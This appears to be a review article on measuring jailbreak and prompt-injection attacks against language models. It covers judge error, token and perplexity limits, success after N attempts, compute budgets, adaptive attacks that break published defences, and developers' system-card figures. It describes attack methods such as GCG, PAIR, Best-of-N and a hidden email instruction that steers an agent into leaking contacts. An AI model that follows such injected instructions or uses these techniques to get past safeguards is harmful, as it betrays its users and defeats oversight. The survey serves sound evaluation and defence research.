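An AI agent asked to summarise the day's email might read a message with hidden instructions to send the user's contacts to a stranger. This case has a fixed reference, because the agent should do what it would have done without those instructions. A program can check whether the agent sent the contacts, so nobody has to judge whether a text is harmful. Rando and colleagues cite AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which testers can measure precisely whether injected instructions achieved the attacker's goal and whether the agent still completed the user's task.

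But the user's task defines only the correct outcome. The attacker's text can use any wording, appear in almost any material the agent reads, and work over several turns. Rando and colleagues therefore count prompt injection among the problems with unbounded attackers. A tester could limit the attacker to, say, one message of 200 words. That limit would be easier to justify for prompt injection than for a jailbreak, since a real attacker may control only a small part of what an agent reads.

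The user's task can also be unclear. If the user asks the agent to deal with whatever the emails request, following instructions in them is part of the task, and the tester has to decide which instructions count as an attack.

### Comparing results without a budget

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a toolbox for testing chat models, argues that text has no natural equivalent of the norm ball for comparing attacks, because realistic attackers have almost unrestricted control over the input. As a result, researchers often compare attacks that used very different numbers of queries and amounts of computation.

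Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how far this can distort a comparison. The published success rates on Llama 2 13B were 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and gave the judge the most promising one, while GCG drew only one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 392 is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

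The harmful requests are not standard either. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 that another group had written to test whether models follow AI companies' usage policies. Some were innocuous, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and answering the other two clearly would not violate it. In the original study, 31% to 52% of the 160 requests, depending on the model, counted as successes without any attack.

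Without a budget, it is also unclear which attacks are trivial. If a prompt contains a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output may well be forbidden, but Rando and colleagues see no meaningful new vulnerability in that. On images, the norm ball rules out the equivalent, which is swapping in another picture. Text researchers have to decide for themselves to exclude such cases, as the *Claudini* team did when an optimiser placed the target in its own input. Repetition is easy to exclude, but it is harder to decide whether to exclude translating a harmful text or finishing one that the attacker has half written.

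Schwinn and colleagues add that testers can't use the unlimited-budget check on jailbreaks. The check works on images because a large enough change is known to succeed, but jailbreaks have no budget to raise, and a successful prompt may not exist. A program that answers every prompt with the same refusal has a true attack success rate of zero, so a measured rate of zero could come from a safe model or an ineffective attack.

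### Language models as judges

Success on an image is a mismatch between two labels. For a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether the reply is harmful, and researchers usually leave this to a second language model, the judge. Suppose the true success rate is α, and the judge flags a share TPR of harmful replies and a share FPR of harmless ones. The expected reported rate is then:

ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

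Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack succeeds exactly half the time on each of two models and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge might flag 76% of the first model's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% of the second's. The attack's reported success rates are then 46% and 60%, so the second model looks less safe although the two are equally safe. Another team found a similar problem in practice when its judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

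A judge's false alarms matter most when an attack produces many replies and needs only one success. Best-of-N, a common attack, randomly changes the characters of a request and can try up to 10,000 versions. If the judge wrongly counts one harmless reply in 1,000 as a success, 10,000 harmless replies will almost certainly include at least one false success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which Schwinn also worked on, compared automated judges with human labellers. The team collected replies by running five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. They kept only replies that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of these. The labellers agreed that the reply was harmful in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless).

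Four other judges then rated a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Changing the threshold for "harmful" did not help. Combining judges did not help either, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correcting for false alarms.

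The results are also relevant to the REINFORCE version of GCG, which uses a judge to guide its search. Given one harmful and one harmless reply that this attack had elicited from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge scored the harmful reply higher only 48% of the time.

An earlier check was far more favourable. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) labelled 2,000 replies themselves and found the HarmBench judge 92% accurate. The two findings are compatible because the studies sampled different replies. Boreiko and colleagues included replies from failed attacks, and plain refusals are easy to classify. The later study started with replies that one judge had already flagged, which are harder to classify. Its result therefore does not mean that judges get half of all replies wrong, but it does show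 that they did badly on flagged replies, which success rates depend on.

Judges can also fail on ordinary text. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) used the HarmBench judge to filter a Llama 2 chat model's answers to standard reading-comprehension questions, and the judge rejected 64.3% of the answers.

### A cap on added tokens

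Some limits on an attacker need no original. The simplest is a fixed number of added tokens, and an experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how arbitrary that number is. They trained three small chat models never to write the word "purple", using questions that invite it, then ran GCG to find added tokens that would bring the word back. For a version of Llama 7B that follows instructions, the search needed the following:

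| Model | Avoids the word on plain questions | Added tokens | GCG steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.6% | 20 | 100 |
| Trained to avoid the word | 100% | at least 100 | more than 500 |
| Also trained against GCG's earlier results | 100% | 300 | 2,300 |

With the longer additions, the attack worked on both trained models, and the second avoided the word only 8.7% of the time. A tester who capped additions at 50 tokens would have concluded that training had solved the problem. With a cap of 200, the tester would have found the failure in the first trained model but missed it in the second.

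Real attackers are not limited to adding 50 or 200 tokens, because chat models accept far longer prompts and typing more takes almost no effort. A cap on added tokens also leaves out attacks that rewrite the request, set up a role-play or spread the request over a long conversation.

### A ceiling on improbable text

GCG's additions usually look like gibberish, so another option is to limit how improbable a prompt may be, as measured by its perplexity. Perplexity is the geometric mean of 1/P over the tokens, where P is the probability a language model gives a token based on the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means the text is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

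A limit on the perplexity of a whole prompt is weak because ordinary prose lowers the average. If 20 tokens have a perplexity of 100,000 and 180 tokens of prose have a perplexity of 20, the whole text has a perplexity of about 47. When Kim and colleagues padded adversarial prompts with ordinary prose, almost all had lower perplexity than any of the natural prompts.

Boreiko and colleagues avoid this by checking every run of eight tokens separately. They also replace the language model with a table of how often pairs of tokens occur in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code. The probability of token w after token v is:

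P(w | v) = C(v, w) / C(v)

C counts occurrences, and Boreiko and colleagues add 1 to each pair's count so that a new pair does not get a probability of zero. Eight tokens contain seven pairs. If each pair has a probability of one in 100, the perplexity is 100. If two of the pairs have a probability of one in a billion, it rises to 10,000, and with three it reaches 100,000. The ceiling is 38,276, which 99.9% of natural text stays within, so the eight tokens in this example can include at most two such rare pairs.

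They then adapted five attacks to respect the ceiling, mostly by discarding candidates that broke it, and ran them on ten open models with 300 HarmBench requests:

| Attack | Average success, no ceiling | Average success, adapted to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| PRS (fixed template plus random token swaps) | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (genetic algorithm) | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
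| BEAST (beam search for fluent text) | 10% | 10% |

The ceiling stopped the standard versions of GCG and PRS almost completely, so a tester who used only those would have thought it a strong defence. The adapted versions still did better than the three attacks designed to produce fluent text. The team used the HarmBench judge to score success, and in their own check it flagged about 4% of harmless replies as harmful, so differences of a few points mean little.

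The ceiling matters as much as ε does on images. On Llama 2 7B, PRS succeeded on 63% of requests at the standard setting. Under a lower ceiling that only 95% of natural text passed, its success rate did not rise much above 25% on a sample of 50 requests.

Boreiko and colleagues prefer pair counts to a language model's own perplexity partly because the counts give the same limit for every model tested. In a comparison on Llama 2 7B, PRS reached 62% under either limit, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation when the limit used the model's own perplexity. They argue that this could make a model look robust when successful prompts exist but take more computation to find.

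Many natural texts exceed the limit. The pair counts come from an officially English-only collection, and when the team translated the 300 HarmBench requests, the limit excluded 68.7% of the Finnish versions, 60.3% of the Hungarian and 37.7% of the French. It excluded only one of the English originals and none of the Chinese or Korean versions. Requests in Finnish are as realistic as requests in English, and a fluent English request can be as harmful as gibberish.

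The limit makes more sense if a company enforces it. If a filter rejects every prompt above the limit, attackers can only use prompts below it, and the test covers what they can do. But the filter will also reject most requests in Finnish unless the company builds a better table.

### The dispute over narrow tasks

Rando and colleagues first made their case in 2025, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They argue that a decade of work on the norm ball brought slow progress even though the goal was exact and gradient attacks were strong. Jailbreak research has vaguer goals and weaker search methods. People still find better attacks by hand than optimisers do, so a developer cannot generate the worst cases automatically and train against them. Rando and colleagues see little hope of solving the open-ended jailbreak problem if researchers cannot solve the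 more limited norm-ball one.

Carlini, a co-author, made a related point in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said researchers know more about testing image classifiers than about anything else in the field. Yet he broke a defence from a leading security conference by changing one character to reverse the direction of the attack. The defence's accuracy fell from 92% on unaltered pictures to 5% under his attack.

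They propose that each paper state its purpose. Showing that a deployed model can do clear and immediate harm is useful even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly. Work that aims at scientific understanding should use formal sub-problems, as image research did with the norm ball.

Schwinn and colleagues likewise propose narrow tasks, such as keeping a model from producing slurs or training it to withhold a key. A program can check the reply for the key, so that test needs no judge. An attacker who does not know the key also cannot succeed by putting it in the prompt and asking the model to repeat it. The tester still has to decide which forms of the key count, since an exact comparison would miss a key written backwards.

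The "purple" experiment is a test of this kind. Kim and colleagues broke every fine-tuning and input-filtering defence they tried, and judge error could not explain the result. But a filter that blocks any reply containing the word "purple" solves the task perfectly. Output filtering also worked on a real benchmark, where they filtered GPT-4's replies with the benchmark's own toxicity detector and cut the toxicity score from 41% to 0%. A narrow task can therefore test a model's training only if the rules exclude such filters.

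The opposing argument is that real attackers are unbounded, so researchers should study them directly. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the field could have defined toy problems for text, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but mostly chose to work on realistic attackers. Schwinn and colleagues discuss the worry that simple tasks could create a false sense of security and have little bearing on real use. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that an exact definition can still be worthless. Their example is a rule that a reply is unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

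This objection is stronger for text than it was for images, where failure inside the norm ball implies failure against less restricted attackers. In text, a model might fail to avoid the common, harmless word "purple" and still reliably refuse dangerous requests, such as those for weapon instructions, or the reverse. Kim and colleagues' result still shows that these training methods could not enforce even an exact rule, which is a reason to doubt them on vaguer ones. The test could give false confidence only if a defense passed it, and in their experiments no fine-tuned model or input filter did.

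Critics also point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of average cases, but say that most models still produce harmful output under attack and that current tests are too unreliable to track the worst case. Other critics would rely on several layers of safeguards. Rando and colleagues agree that these protect users, but say they also make systems too complex and opaque for outsiders to test rigorously.

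Schwinn and colleagues promised a retrospective on their proposals, but it does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. Members of the same Munich group have since worked on making tests comparable. *AdversariaLLM* corrects errors in how existing tools split prompts into tokens. This correction raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, using the same weights, requests and algorithm.

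## From 2024: measuring the attacker's effort

A cap on added tokens or a ceiling on perplexity restricts what an attacker may type. Testers can instead let the attacker type anything and record what success costs. Security engineers have long rated systems this way, and they call the computation needed to break one its work factor. For language models, testers count four kinds of effort:

- Attempts. One attempt consists of a prompt, the model's reply and a verdict on that reply.
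- Queries, or runs of the target model. One attempt can involve a great many. GCG runs the model 256,000 times to produce a single 20-token addition.
- Computation, counted in arithmetic operations.
- Hours of work by people.

### Success after N attempts

The success rate after N attempts, written ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. It drew attention in 2024, when Hughes and others showed in Best-of-N that randomly changing the letters of a request succeeds for more requests as the number of attempts grows.

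If every attempt at a request has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 230 attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, but a test that allows one attempt per request would measure a success rate of 1%.

An average success rate of 1% can also hide differences between requests. For example, half of them might succeed 2% of the time and the other half never.

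| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% |
| 230 | 90.1% | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50.0% |

A single-attempt test cannot distinguish these two models, and a ten-attempt test barely can. But with enough attempts, an attacker succeeds on every request to the first model and on no more than half of the requests to the second.

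Real success curves also flatten as attempts increase. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan, whose strongest prompt injections got past Anthropic's model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance, ten attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time and 100 attempts 99%. Either some cases were much harder than others, or the later attempts were too similar to the earlier ones to add much.

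### Forecasting large N from a small sample

Making 1,000 attempts at every request is slow, so testers would like to predict the result from 100. The obvious method is to put each request's share of successes into the formula above. This fails for requests with no successes in the sample, because it predicts that they will never succeed. A request with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt has a 74% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

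Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating how the probabilities are spread over all the requests. They assume that the spread follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The smaller α is, the more requests have a chance close to zero. For large N, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded then shrinks in proportion to N^−α. If a tester has measured the success rate after n attempts, the forecast for a larger number N is

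ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

Suppose 40% of the requests have still not succeeded after 100 attempts. Increasing the number of attempts tenfold multiplies that share by 10^−α. If α is 0.5, the factor is about 0.32, which leaves 13%. If α is 0.16, the factor is about 0.69, which leaves 28%.

To test the forecasts, Feng and colleagues tried all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests to measure the success rates as scored by the judges, then used the estimator to predict the rate after 1,000 attempts from only 100 per request. Its forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The largest error was about six points, and nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

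The Beta assumption passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the fit was borderline or too many requests had success rates near 0 or 1. A plain Beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds, which is false for the mixture in the table above. For such cases, Feng and colleagues extend the formula so that a share π of the requests never succeeds and the overall success rate levels off at 1 − π. But π is hard to estimate from 100 attempts, because a request that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of failing all 100.

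The choice of judge can matter more than the forecast. After 1,000 attempts with randomly altered text on Llama 3.1 8B, the measured success rate was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other.

### Attempts needed for a chosen success rate

The same model of the probabilities can answer the reverse question. Budget@τ is the predicted number of attempts needed to succeed on a share τ of the requests:

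Budget@τ ≈ n · ((1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ))^(1/α)

In the example with 40% of requests left after 100 attempts, the budget for 90% success is 100 × 4², or 1,600 attempts, if α is 0.5. With α at 0.16 it is about 580,000. A slightly wrong α can therefore change the answer enormously. (The paper says at one point that risk grows quickly when α is small, but its own formula and results show the reverse.)

Feng and colleagues used samples of 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts would be needed for 95% success. Their three predictions were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The predictions were close enough to be useful, but none of the true numbers was more than two and a half times the sample size. A forecast of half a million attempts from a sample of 200 would be much less reliable.

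Budgets are also easier to compare than single success rates, because the ranking of two attacks can change with N. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, random letter changes did worse than a model trained to write adversarial additions. By the 15th attempt the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

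### Computation as the unit

Counting attempts treats a request typed once and a search over thousands of candidates as equal. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. One pass through a model takes about

2 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

operations, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. Every part of the attack goes into the total, including any model that writes the prompts and the judge that checks the replies. The team then plots the share of requests broken so far against the average amount of computation per request. The main summary figure is the computation at which an attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

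They tested three attacks on ten small open models, with up to ten steps per request and ten repetitions. JailBroken puts the request into one of eight fixed templates, chosen at random. PAIR has a second model rewrite the request, and GCG uses gradients to guide its changes to the prompt. Each cell below gives the success rate on HarmBench after ten steps, then the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate, in trillions of operations.

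| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before instruction training | 100%, 59.3 | 100%, 11.2 | 100%, 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on example answers | 31%, not reached | 42%, not reached | 50%, 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 54%, 503.6 | 79%, 72.4 | 90%, 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99%, 20.0 | 99%, 15.5 | 99%, 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73%, 399.7 | 97%, 38.9 | 94%, 22.8 |
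| Qwen3 4B | 36%, not reached | 98%, 31.3 | 86%, 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 67%, 189.0 | 75%, 44.8 | 83%, 24.5 |

The benefit of the new unit is clearest in the first row, where all three attacks succeeded on every request but GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as JailBroken to reach the halfway point. On Tulu 3, the success rates alone already show that the later stages of training made the model easier to break.

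The extra safety training for Qwen3 4B, which used attacks written in ordinary language, made PAIR less successful and increased the computation it needed, but it made GCG almost twice as successful. The training also worked unevenly across kinds of harm. The computation JailBroken needed to reach 50% success on that model differed by a factor of about five between them, and was high for harassment and low for cybercrime. An average over all requests would hide the category that takes the least computation, which is the one an attacker would look for.

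GCG took 20 times as much computation on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, while JailBroken took only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects mainly against attacks that require a lot of computation. But part of the difference arises because the larger model has about 15 times as many weights, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation even if it is no harder to fool. GCG spends most of its computation on such passes. A JailBroken step consists mostly of running the judge, an 8-billion-weight model that reads about 2,000 tokens and uses the same amount of computation whatever the target is.

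The totals look too low. By the paper's formulas, one JailBroken step on an 8-billion-weight model takes about 36 trillion operations, almost all of them for the judge, yet the table lists that attack as reaching 50% after 9.2 trillion. If the same discrepancy affects every row, comparisons between rows are probably safer than the absolute numbers.

"Not reached" also means only that ten steps were too few. Ten steps with 128 candidates each are 1,280 trials, about 0.5% of what GCG used in its original experiments. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they used no adaptive attacks, which would probably have lowered the measured effort. They don't weight successes by severity, so a rude message counts as much as working malware.

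Another difficulty is that attackers can do the compute-heavy optimisation on a smaller model instead of the target. Additions that the team optimised on the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model worked on 15% of the requests when tried on Qwen3 8B. More computation on the small model did not raise this rate much, but the successes took a fraction of the computation of a direct attack.

### Adaptive attackers with unlimited computation

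Measuring the effort an attack takes makes sense only if the tester has used a good attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The most resistant of the four filters they tested still let through 71% of attacks. The team checked the successes by hand to rule out errors by the judge.

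The original evaluations had mostly used fixed collections of old attack prompts, or general-purpose optimisers not adapted to the defence. One defence let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed collection, but 96% under an adaptive search. Knowledge of the defence also counts as a resource for the attacker. Against another defence, the search had a success rate of 76% without any information about how the defence worked and 95% with full information.

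Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computation because they wanted to know whether a defence works, and the result of a search that stops early depends on the limit as well as the defence. They follow the practice in cryptography, where the attacker is assumed to know the design and have ample computing power. A cipher can still be secure against such an attacker if breaking it would take more computing power than anyone could assemble. They therefore consider a defence insecure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours, even if running the cluster is expensive.

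Ehghaghi and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same results. They argue that evaluations went wrong by ignoring what attacks cost, and that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile rather than impossible. If a defence breaks only after a day of attack on a large cluster, they would record a high price, while Nasr and colleagues would record a failure. Which result matters more depends on the attacker. A price of a few dollars per success can make attacks unprofitable for a spammer who earns cents from each message. It will not stop someone who needs a single dangerous answer, so the test with no limit on effort is the right one for that threat.

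Choosing a search method is harder for text than it was for images, where PGD broke defences better than any person could. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable", because the space of prompts is huge and discrete and a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They generally recommend methods that work directly on text. In one, a language model proposes attacks and learns from the scores they receive. In another, a genetic algorithm keeps the best prompts and has a language model vary them. Gradient attacks did sometimes work, and their own reached 96% against one of the 12 defences.

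The fourth method was human red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to test it. More than 500 people took part in an online competition and together found successful attacks in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. On a selected subset, the participants together succeeded 100% of the time and the automated search 69%. The effort was unequal, since hundreds of people were compared with one program. Still, the automated search alone would have missed almost a third of the failures, so its success rate underestimated what an attacker could do.

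Testers also cannot assume that attacks will rank the same against different defences. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, found that the attacks that did best before an adaptive defence reacted were not always the best afterwards. They also propose a measure that depends less on lucky attempts. They fix different first tokens for a reply, sample many continuations of each, and estimate how often each opening leads to harm. On several models, this revealed risky openings that a yes-or-no verdict on a single safe-looking reply would have missed.

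### What developers report in 2026

Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The card that Anthropic published in June 2026 lists red-teaming by outsiders, tests with adaptive attackers for each setting in which the model works, and a live bug bounty, in which people compete to find successful attacks. These are the published success rates for prompt injection against Anthropic's models:

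| Model and test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strongest attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
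| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from the model's February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat. The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Some of these numbers can be compared. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same test with the same number of attempts, so the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is a real improvement on that test. The two results for Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface show that the safeguards helped but still let more than half of the attacks through by the 200th attempt. With the same model and number of attempts, the result in coding was 0%, which shows how much the setting matters.

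The 63% for Opus 4.5 and the 2.0% for Opus 5 do not show a thirtyfold improvement, because one test allowed 100 attempts and the other 15, and the attacks may also differ. Scores on the same benchmark can also become incomparable when its grading changes. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, maintain a benchmark with 19 scenarios. According to the reference page *Gray Swan*, the firm and Anthropic found and corrected grading errors in it while evaluating Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Scores from before and after the correction should not be ranked together.

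Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 web browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, and real attackers do not choose their scenarios at random.

OpenAI has reported effort in hours instead of attempts. Its system card for GPT-5 describes more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts, or roughly 22 hours each. The total shows that OpenAI paid for a serious search, but readers cannot convert it into a success rate or compare it with Anthropic's 200 attempts without knowing how long testers took to find each successful attack and how many testers found none. VentureBeat notes that the card for the later GPT-5.2 gives no success rates by number of attempts.

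A count of successful attacks also doesn't measure their severity. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 grades jailbreaks by severity and reports no evidence of any in the critical class. Grading by severity fills a gap that Ehghaghi and colleagues noted in their own method, but the result still depends on how hard the testers looked.

Not all of the Institute's tests concern attackers, either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the outline of the November 2026 system card, which puts prompt injection under agent safety and the Institute's testing under alignment, which covers how the model behaves of its own accord. A system card's mention of government testing is therefore not in itself evidence that the model resists jailbreaks.

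A blocking rate for one known technique is even weaker evidence. In mid-2026, a jailbreak led the US government to put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through, 230 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. If the classifier instead always missed the same 1% of requests, repeating a blocked request would not help. The published rate is consistent with both cases, and it does not cover attackers who switch to another technique.

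### When attacks become cheaper

The effort a successful attack takes is an upper bound on the least effort an attacker needs, because an easier attack may exist. Accuracy under attack is likewise an upper bound on robust accuracy. Small image classifiers have certificates that bound robust accuracy from below, but no language model has a comparable proof that breaking it takes at least a given number of attempts or operations.

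The bound also falls over time, in every unit. Each attempt costs less as the models that write the prompts become cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, less than its predecessor, and reports that it produces text up to 30% faster. At that price, 230 attempts cost about $6.40 if the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 for each. Falling prices change the dollar figure but not the number of attempts, so a report that gives only dollars soon goes out of date.

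Better algorithms also reduce the computation an attack needs. In *Claudini*, optimisers written by AI agents reached a far lower loss than earlier methods with the same amount of computation. Hours of expert work are an unstable unit too, because agents can take over some of that work, as they did with some of the image defences in *AutoAdvExBench*. The same defence might take specialists a week to break in 2025 and an agent an afternoon in 2026.

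Finally, the average effort per request is an accurate measure only if every attacker starts from nothing. Someone who finds a prompt that works on many requests can publish it, and others then need only copy it until the developer blocks it.
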